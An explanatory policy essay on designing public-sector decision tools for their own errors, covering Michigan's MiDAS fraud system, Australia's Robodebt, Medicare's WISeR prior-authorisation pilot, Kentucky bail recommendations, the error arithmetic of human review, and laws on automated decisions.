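# Designing government decision tools that expect the algorithm to err

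## Why a decision tool should be designed for its own mistakes

A decision tool is software that gives a public official information, a score, a flag or a recommendation about a case the official decides, such as a judge setting bail, an adjudicator granting unemployment benefits or a caseworker looking into a report of child neglect. Agencies often turn to these tools because they have more cases than their staff can handle. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that early in the pandemic, US state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their usual number of claims. Minnesota's officials estimated they needed about 4,000 staff and had 1,500.

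Officials make plenty of mistakes without software. By the federal government's measure, 45% of denials of food assistance in 2023 were improper, meaning inaccurate or procedurally incorrect. So a tool can be worth having even if it errs. But its design should account for the cases it gets wrong, because any of them may end in an adverse decision (a denial, a detention, a penalty or another decision against the person concerned), and software repeats the same mistake in every similar case.

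### One claim from application to appeal

US unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own. The example here is an invented claimant, a night-shift aide in a nursing home. Her claim goes through the stages that Ho and colleagues describe. Magesh, Martin and colleagues, who built and tested a tool with Colorado's labor department, also describe these stages in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026).

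The aide files a claim, says that she quit, and mentions in passing that the ward was short-staffed and unsafe. Software may already be involved at this stage, such as a chatbot that answers questions about eligibility or a program that screens new claims for fraud. The agency notifies her employer, which can dispute the claim. The employer replies that it dismissed her for sleeping on duty.

The two accounts conflict, so the adjudicator has to question both sides, a stage called fact-finding that can take weeks. Many adjudicators in Colorado kept their own banks of questions, some in spreadsheets, and pasted and edited them for each claim. Magesh and colleagues' tool takes over part of that work. One language model lists topics to follow up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks topics and adds instructions. A second model then drafts questions, and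 the adjudicator edits, deletes or adds to them.

The adjudicator then decides whether the aide earned enough in the relevant period and whether she left through no fault of her own. A tool can propose the answer at this step.

Quality review happens after the decision and covers few files. The US Department of Labor audits 60 to 100 determinations per state each quarter and takes points off for thin fact-finding, misapplied law or inadequate written reasons. A determination needs at least 95 points out of 100 to pass, and a state meets the standard if 75% pass. According to Ho and colleagues, states met that standard only 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019. A sample of that size can measure a state agency's overall performance, but it will almost certainly miss the aide's claim. Some quality review also uses AI, as at the Social Security Administration, where it helps flag potential errors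 in disability decisions.

If she loses, she can appeal to an administrative law judge, and so can the employer if she wins. In Michigan, judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of cases in the year to September 2016, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Hearings often bring out facts that the agency didn't have.

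### Predictions, recommended actions and analysis flags

The same tool can present its output as a prediction, a recommended action or an analysis flag. A prediction estimates a fact or future event without recommending an action, such as "30% chance that this claim ends in an overpayment". A recommended action states what the official should decide, such as "deny, dismissed for misconduct". An analysis flag points out that a finding, reason or piece of evidence seems to be missing or inconsistent, without proposing an outcome, such as "the employer alleges sleeping on duty; the file contains no reply from the claimant".

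Colorado's topic list is close to a set of analysis flags, since a topic for follow-up favours neither side. But these categories can overlap. For example, a prediction shown in red above some threshold works much like a recommendation to deny, even if the manual calls it something else.

### What goes wrong, and what a reviewer can see

A reviewer is whoever checks the tool's output at a given step, often the official and sometimes a second person. Some kinds of error are much easier for a reviewer to catch than others.

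Data may be wrong or missing. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that a fault in importing data often caused Michigan's fraud-detection system to produce accusations without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. A reviewer can spot a wrong figure if the file contains something to check it against, such as a payslip. A missing document is harder to notice because the reviewer has to know what a complete file would contain.

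A decision tool can err because a programmer coded a rule wrongly or because the rule itself was bad. Income averaging is the standard example of a bad rule. Suppose a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the thirteen fortnights she then spends on benefits. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year. Software that divides this by 26 credits her with $1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen on benefits, and calculates a debt she doesn't owe. A reviewer who rechecks the division will find it correct. Only pay records for each fortnight expose the error, and the file may not include them. The mistake is easier to find by looking at many reversed decisions together than by reviewing any single case.

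Statistical models, which learn patterns from past cases, can be accurate overall but wrong about someone unusual, such as a musician with eleven employers in one year. A human reviewer can probably help most in such cases, because the unusual fact is often plain from the file. But the reviewer needs to know whether the model already accounted for it.

Bias against a group is very hard to detect when cases are reviewed one at a time. If a model gives one group's claims higher risk scores than equally sound claims from everyone else, each score can still look plausible. Reviewers need to compare error rates across many cases to see the pattern. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) argue in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that simple hand-written rules, as well as machine-learning models, can encode the prejudices of the people who commission them.

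Language models add invented text. Ho and colleagues cite New York City's chatbot, which gave landlords the false answer that they could reject tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. A reviewer can catch an invented rule or quotation by opening the source, if the tool links to it and the reviewer has time. An omission from a summary is harder to catch, because the reviewer would have to read the whole file, which the agency introduced the summary to avoid.

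Even an obvious error may go uncorrected because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. In one form, the reviewer acts on a wrong output. The adjudicator denies the aide's claim because the screen reads "deny", although an email in the file confirms her complaint about staffing. Even a tool that never proposes an outcome can cause the other form, in which the reviewer fails to act because the tool flagged nothing. The adjudicator assumes the file is complete because no flag appears, although the aide's reply to the accusation is missing.

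Experiments are the better way to measure how often officials do either. Scandals are poor evidence because it is seldom possible to tell whether the staff involved were inattentive or had instructions that left them no choice.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan deployed its Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. The state's unemployment agency was under financial pressure. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) reports a $3.8 billion debt to the federal government in 2010 and an auditor's finding that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

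The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The software used "logic trees", chains of fixed rules that the agency supplied and controlled. When wages reported by an employer did not fit the benefits a person had claimed, it sent that person a questionnaire. Claimants had ten days to answer online or fourteen on paper, and missing the deadline led to a default finding that they had knowingly misled the agency. For those who did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant also indicated that the false information was unintentional. The program had no way to assess intent. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state could seize tax refunds and then wages.

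Up to the questionnaire, the process was roughly an analysis flag, a sign that two records disagreed and that somebody should find out why. Under its rules, the agency then decided the case on the basis of an unanswered question.

Accounts of the damage differ because they count different things. Magesh and colleagues report more than 20,000 falsely accused claimants and fines of up to $100,000. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that an early review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, which gives the 93% error rate that Carr and many others repeat. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's larger, completed review reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

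A less famous figure from the same review matters more for design. In another 22,589 cases, the computer had started the matter and the agency had then referred it to an investigator. The agency reversed 44% of those findings as well, so nearly 10,000 bad findings got past a person. (The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure what investigators contributed, since nobody assigned cases at random and the agency was reviewing itself.)

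The likely explanation is that staff worked with the same information and rules as the software. According to the court, staff who made fraud determinations applied the same logic trees. When the agency was about halfway through reviewing the cases with staff involvement, it traced 72% of the reversals to its practice of averaging wages over a whole quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Even an attentive investigator will reach the same wrong answer as the software if they have only the quarterly total and follow the same rule.

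In some cases, it is doubtful that a person made the decision. An agency witness believed that an examiner had made the fraud determinations against one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. But the court observed that the system's log showed the word "batch", which marked an automatic change, beside each stage of the decision, and that the stages were seconds apart.

Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7%. In the other 62,784, nobody appealed. Many claimants learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. Carr writes that by then people had lost homes to foreclosure and gone bankrupt. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the claimants.

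### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the averaging mistake nationally from 2015 to November 2019. It compared annual tax data with fortnightly welfare payments and raised debts based on the average. The method, as used, was neither accurate nor lawful, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Murray and colleagues quote the commission's finding that the online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts. Recipients had to disprove a debt themselves, with payslips that could be years old. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

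### The design premise

An agency that puts 100,000 cases a year through a tool with a 2% error rate should expect 2,000 wrong outputs. Better software lowers that number, but no agency should plan on zero. The agency therefore has to state, before the tool goes live, who will notice an error, what information they will use to notice it, and what power they will have to change the result.

A caseworker who checks a tool's decisions sees one file at a time and will miss a biased model or a bad rule, so somebody also has to look across cases. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider a body with power to audit automated decisions.

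Michigan's unemployment agency later agreed, in a court settlement it described in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), to keep obtaining wage records that assign wages to a particular week. Such records help a reviewer more than any instruction to look harder, because even a careful reviewer can't find the error in a quarterly total.

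The reviewer's power to overrule the system is the easiest part of the design to get wrong without anyone noticing. Michigan's consultants had advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review them. But their proposal required a manager's approval only when the examiner disagreed with the system. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), assessors in Australia's aged-care system now have even less power, because they cannot override the support package that a program calculates from their assessments.

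## Deciding where a human enters the process

An agency that gives a person the power to overrule a tool also has to decide which cases that person reviews, and whether she sees them before or after the tool produces its output. These choices determine how many errors she can catch, how much time she spends on cases with nothing wrong, and what happens to claims that nobody reviews.

### Five structures

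In high-stakes work, agencies commonly have an official approve every case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, child welfare staff see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when they decide whether to investigate a report. The score predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that the county stresses its supervisors' full discretion. Having an official approve every case makes someone accountable for each outcome and gives unusual facts in the file a chance to affect the decision. But it is expensive, and it is monotonous because at a 2% error rate, the official sees 49 sound outputs for every bad one.

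A cheaper arrangement is to have people review only the exceptions. The tool finishes routine cases, and a person decides those that meet some test, such as conflicting records or a large sum of money. At automated passport gates, for example, a traveller whose face matches the photograph walks through, and a border officer checks everyone else. The weakness is that no one reviews an error in a case that looks routine. Michigan's fraud system shows how much harm such errors can do when the automatic outcome is a penalty.

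An agency can avoid that by letting the tool grant but never refuse, so that a person makes every adverse decision. Medicare's WISeR pilot, described below, works this way. Most applicants are approved quickly, and staff spend their time on the cases where a mistake would hurt the applicant. However, wrongful grants go unnoticed, and claimants later have to repay some of them as overpayments. The agency also has to consider whom a grant could harm. Paying the nursing-home aide automatically is a decision against her employer, who has a right to contest it. Releasing a defendant or closing a report of child neglect looks like a favourable decision, but a mistake there can injure somebody who isn't a party to the case.

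In a fourth structure, the official decides first and the tool then checks the decision. The Social Security Administration uses AI this way to help flag potential errors in disability decisions. This order prevents the official from copying the tool's answer. But the agency saves no time on the decision itself, and an official who has just written a decision may be reluctant to reopen it.

Finally, two people can decide independently. In England's public breast screening programme, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a further reader or a panel can settle disagreements. If each reader misjudges one in ten yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in one case in a hundred, and they will disagree in 18. The agency has to pay for at least two decisions on every case, and it loses much of the benefit if both people see the tool's output first, because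 they are then likely to make the same mistakes.

One process can combine these structures. An unemployment agency could pay a claim automatically when worker and employer agree on the facts, give disputed claims to an adjudicator, and require a second independent adjudicator before any finding of fraud.

### When review adds errors

More review sounds safer, but reviewers also change outputs that were right. Whether review helps depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of cases the tool gets wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those errors that reviewers correct. An override is any decision that departs from the tool's output, and the false override rate, *f*, is the share of the tool's correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

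*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand term counts errors reviewers missed, and the right-hand term counts errors they introduced. Without review, the total share of errors would be *e*, so review lowers it only if *ce* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

If a tool errs in 5% of 10,000 cases, it makes 500 errors. Reviewers who check every case and catch 40% of the errors correct 200 and leave 300. If they also wrongly override 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, they add 285 errors. The agency ends up with 585 errors, compared with 500 without review. To break even, reviewers would have to lower their false override rate to about 2.1%.

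The margin is so thin because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, and it gets thinner as the software improves. With a tool that errs in 1% of cases and the same catch rate, reviewers avoid adding errors overall only if they spoil no more than about one correct output in 250. So if an agency buys a better model and keeps the same reviewers, people who used to reduce the number of errors can begin to increase it.

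A total of this kind treats all errors as equally bad, which few agencies believe. Suppose that the tool proposes to grant 8,000 of the 10,000 claims and deny 2,000, and that it is wrong in 5% of each. With the same catch and false override rates, the results are:

| Cases that reviewers see | Number reviewed | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
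| Every case | 10,000 | 288 | 297 | 585 |
| Proposed denials only | 2,000 | 60 | 457 | 517 |

Reviewing every case nearly triples wrongful denials, because reviewers turn 228 correct grants into denials. Reviewing only the proposed denials takes a fifth of the labour. It reduces wrongful denials by 40 but adds 57 wrongful grants, which is worthwhile if the agency considers a wrongful denial at least one and a half times as bad as a wrongful grant.

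This is the best argument for granting automatically and leaving denials to humans, though it assumes that reviewers handle both kinds of output equally well, which they may not. Judges, for example, often detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, which would make reviewing every case look even worse for defendants.

Exceptions-only review can leave fewer total errors if the tool selects cases well. Suppose it sends reviewers 1,000 cases that contain 300 of its 500 errors. If they correct 120 of those errors and wrongly change 21 of the 700 sound outputs, 401 errors remain overall. Review would still reduce total errors if they wrongly changed as many as 17% of those sound outputs. The other 200 errors remain because no one is assigned to look for them.

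The agency cannot use any of this until it has measured *c* and *f* on cases with known answers, for instance by placing fictitious cases with known mistakes in the queue. The rates also depend on the type of error. In Michigan, investigators probably caught almost none of the averaging errors.

### What experiments on combined decisions found

Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. In decision tasks, the loss was 0.27 standard deviations.

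The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations relative to the AI alone. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the machine is wrong. This pattern is awkward for governments, which tend to buy a tool because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff.

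But the same meta-analysis found that people with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. Which comparison matters depends on what the agency would otherwise do. If the law requires an official to decide anyway, the relevant comparison is with unaided officials, and a decent tool will probably help. If the agency could lawfully let the software finish the case, it should compare the combination with the software alone, and the results for that comparison are discouraging.

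The experiments provide less evidence about the other structures. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the meta-analysis can't show how automatic grants or exceptions-only review would perform. The systems are also older than the language models that agencies now buy.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes when people and models work together, and they ask anyone who advertises a "human in the loop" to show what effect the human has. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three goals that the phrase conflates: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, and forming a team with it that outperforms either the person or the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' headline figure measures success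 only at the last and hardest of these goals.

A review process can be worth having even if it misses that goal. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a better standard for government than the raw error count. By that standard, the denials-only review in the table could succeed even though total errors rise slightly.

### Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

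Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. Doctors treating Medicare patients have traditionally needed advance permission for only a short list of procedures. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, lengthened that list in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that the six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse. They include steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes, on which Medicare's spending had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

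A private company in each state reviews the requests, using software and clinical staff. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but a human clinician must review every "non-affirmation", the programme's term for a refusal. The clinician who provides this safeguard works for the contractor, not the government.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) adds further protections. The company should normally answer within three days, or two in urgent cases. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. A doctor may also perform the procedure without a request. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and a clinician has to examine every such claim.

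On paper, prior authorisation under WISeR is close to the denials-only arrangement in the table. But under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a share of the savings when it refuses a request and no resubmission or appeal overturns the refusal. The company therefore gives up possible revenue each time one of its clinicians approves a request that the software would have refused.

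To offset this, CMS audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccuracy and pays only once per patient for a given service, so a company that refuses requests carelessly has to process the resubmissions at its own expense. It also withholds or recovers the payment after a successful appeal. These measures depend on somebody noticing the mistake, and few people appealed in Michigan. If a patient gives up, the company keeps its payment unless an audit happens to select the case.

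The rule about refusals also leaves out other bad outcomes. A company can dismiss a request that has a missing or invalid patient number, for example, and dismissed requests get no review for medical necessity. Many dismissals will be harmless, such as those for services that don't need permission, but a patient whose clinic mistyped a number still has to wait.

Delays can also happen without anyone having to approve them. CBS News describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get an injection that used to take one trip. His clinic then wanted him to make a third visit to complete paperwork, and he hasn't gone.

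Use of the targeted services fell in the first six months of the prior authorization pilot. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared changes in the six states with changes in the rest of the country. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier baseline, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. The drop could reflect clinicians correctly refusing useless procedures, clinicians approving the software's mistakes, or doctors no longer requesting approval.

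Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent letters between January and March 2026 challenging four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The letters became public in October through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, critics argue that clinicians with heavy workloads will often defer to the AI, so their sign-off is too weak a safeguard. This fear is reasonable but remains a prediction. CMS could test it by recording how often clinicians reject a proposed denial, and by having other clinicians judge a sample of the same requests without seeing the software's output.

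Congress has not stopped Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot. The House Appropriations Committee moved to block it in June (Olsen, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). In July the Senate voted along party lines to defeat an attempt to end it (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

### What the law requires

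Legislators have been more willing to require a human than to specify what the human must achieve. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can still automate such decisions if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests. Automation is also allowed if the person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human intervention, state her view and contest the result.

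Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency might try to avoid it by adding a token reviewer. European data protection authorities say that oversight must be meaningful and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A benefits agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score could face the same argument, even if it calls the score a mere prediction.

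The UK has since loosened its rule on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act keeps a general restriction on such decisions only where they rely on specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Many disability benefit decisions use health data and so stay under this stricter rule. An agency can automate other significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

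Guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh the output alongside all the other information, rather than rubber-stamp it, and to have real authority to depart from it. Green points out that the regulator's 2020 guidance also warned that a decision may count as solely automated if humans agree with the system too often. The agreement rate is a poor test by itself. If a tool is right in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time, but so might someone who reads nothing and overrides one case in twenty at random.

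Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires more human involvement when a system's potential impact is greater. It sorts systems into four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, the process must include defined points of human intervention, and a person must make the final decision.

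The EU AI Act goes furthest in regulating design. It classes many public-sector uses as high-risk, including tools that assess eligibility for public benefits or help examine asylum and visa applications. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

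Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, the fields in which governments are most likely to use the technology.

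The Act also sets lighter rules for some tools used after a human has done the work. A tool in a listed field can avoid being classed as high-risk if it only improves the result of finished human work, or if it only detects departures from earlier decision patterns and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. The exemption does not apply if the tool profiles individuals.

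These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or similarly significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision must have access to timely human review and an appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't govern state programmes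 such as unemployment insurance.

State unemployment agencies have a different problem because the federal rules they follow can conflict. They must pay benefits promptly but leave determinations to "merit staff", civil servants hired through open, non-political procedures. Ho and colleagues argue that states have to choose which rule to break when claims surge. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their benefits. Federal guidance is contradictory about how much of a determination software may make. Having an official click "approve" on every automated result may satisfy the staffing rule on paper, but it either recreates the backlog or leaves the official too little time to check anything. Paying undisputed claims automatically would ease the backlog, but the state could be challenged over who made the determination.

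### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules rest on a mistake. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other official or vendor texts that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

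Green argues on empirical grounds that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, because they follow bad advice and reject good advice. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system. In several experiments, explanations of an output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. In one field study, London police officers judged computer-generated face matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Green adds that a risk score can lead a reviewer to give risk more weight than other considerations without noticing that she is deciding differently.

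If that is right, a requirement for oversight can do harm by making a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is pointless. In Green's view, if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have kept the tool away from judges until someone had improved it.

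Oversight rules also shift blame to lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose to buy it had far more influence over the outcome than the detective did.

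Green would keep people in the process, but he wants agencies to stop assuming that human oversight works. Under what he calls institutional oversight, an agency must justify the whole arrangement in a written report before it starts. The report must show that the use crosses no red line, such as violating fundamental rights, and that the algorithm suits the decision. The algorithm's role should be smaller the more a decision depends on individual discretion and the less trustworthy the algorithm is for the stakes involved. People should decide alone where discretion is important and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion, it can have the larger role, and too much human involvement may make decisions worse.

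If people and software share the decision, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with experiments on laypeople, which can find the obvious failures cheaply, then running experiments with the officials who will use the tool, and monitoring it after launch. In the terms used above, the agency would have to produce *c* and *f* before deployment. When Green wrote, he found no policy that required such tests of the human and the algorithm together.

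The report then goes to the public or an elected body for approval. His model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's consent before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must respond to objections.

### Replies to Green

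One objection is that Green is too pessimistic about human reviewers. His own survey of the evidence includes an evaluation in Allegheny County which found that staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors. He also accepts that better design could help, for instance by asking officials for a preliminary judgement before showing them the tool's output. The evidence that review can't be assumed to work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it doesn't work. Green's proposal depends only on the weaker claim, since it puts the burden of proof on the agency.

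That burden is open to objection. When evidence is missing, Green mostly defaults to human decision-making, which would be cautious if human decisions were reliably good and prompt. In benefits work they often aren't. Ho and colleagues also want rigorous evaluation, and they argue that US agencies that adopt AI without it are probably already breaking the law. But they would ask whether the human or the automated process carries the greater risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit. Under that approach, the agency has to justify its existing process too, and a backlog counts against it. This seems the fairer comparison, provided the agency tests the full process, including its reviewers, rather than relying on the vendor's accuracy figure.

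Gaube and colleagues instead divide oversight into layers rather than expecting one reviewer to do everything. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another monitors the aggregate results and redesigns the system, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may be impossible in some settings. Much of Green's criticism concerns only the person who sees individual outputs, and his proposal would strengthen the layers above that person. Biased models and bad rules have to be handled in those upper layers in any case.

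Democratic approval is the weakest part of the proposal. Elected bodies can approve bad tools or keep them running despite public criticism, as happened with Robodebt. The Senate's party-line vote on WISeR suggests that legislators may divide over the policy behind a tool without examining how its reviewers perform. A published test result would at least give opponents something specific to argue about. If Michigan had been required to test its system on a few hundred past claims and compare the findings with weekly pay records, it would probably have found the averaging error before accusing anyone.

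## Showing the official a recommended action

What the screen shows a reviewer may also affect how many errors she catches. If it shows "30% risk," she still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas if it shows "Detain," someone at the agency or the vendor has already made that decision.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

The designer turns a prediction into a recommendation by setting a threshold, the level of risk at which the advice changes. Suppose a bail tool estimates a 30% chance that a defendant will commit an offence if the judge releases him before trial. Releasing ten defendants like him would allow about three offences that detention would have prevented, while detaining all ten would jail about seven people needlessly.

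If ten people each have a 30% predicted risk of offending, releasing them all would lead to about three offences, and detaining them all would mean about seven needless detentions. If the designer counts a missed offence as four times as bad as a needless detention, releasing them has a harm score of 3 × 4 = 12 and detaining them has a score of 7, so the tool displays "detain". If the designer counts both mistakes equally, the scores are 3 and 7, so the tool displays "release" for the same predictions.

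More generally, if a missed offence is *k* times as bad as a needless detention, detaining is the less costly choice whenever the risk *p* satisfies

*kp* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(*k* + 1)

The threshold is therefore 20% when *k* is 4 and 50% when *k* is 1. (The formula treats justified detention as free. Counting the cost of jailing people who would have offended raises the threshold somewhat.)

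The threshold at which a tool recommends an action also implies how its designer weighed the two kinds of error. If a tool recommends detention once the risk of an offence reaches 5%, its designer has treated one missed offence as equal to 19 needless detentions, perhaps without realising it. Agencies should publish this ratio, because a legislator or a defence lawyer can argue about it without knowing any statistics.

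An official who sees only the recommendation "detain" can't tell a 21% risk from a 95% risk. When the recommendation looks wrong, she also can't tell whether the problem is the risk estimate or the threshold for detention. If the estimate is wrong about this defendant, perhaps because a record is out of date, she should correct it. If the estimate is sound but she thinks the threshold is too low, she disagrees with a policy that applies to everyone.

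### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one changed officials' decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes an exception in Kentucky, where judges had the scores before they received recommendations.

Kentucky's score came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a past misdemeanour conviction added two. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee called a judge and described the case. The employee could mention the risk level but not the points behind it, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

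On 8 June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls "lenient bail". The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. Release without a money requirement could make a large difference to a defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who couldn't pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

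The legislature's threshold was much more lenient than the judges' own practice. It recommended lenient bail for scores below 14, which covered about 90% of cases, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges already did, and a cut-off of 2 on the same scores would have pushed them to be stricter.

Albright analysed the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, while the scoring stayed the same. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences so that a change in who was arrested wouldn't look like a change in how judges behaved.

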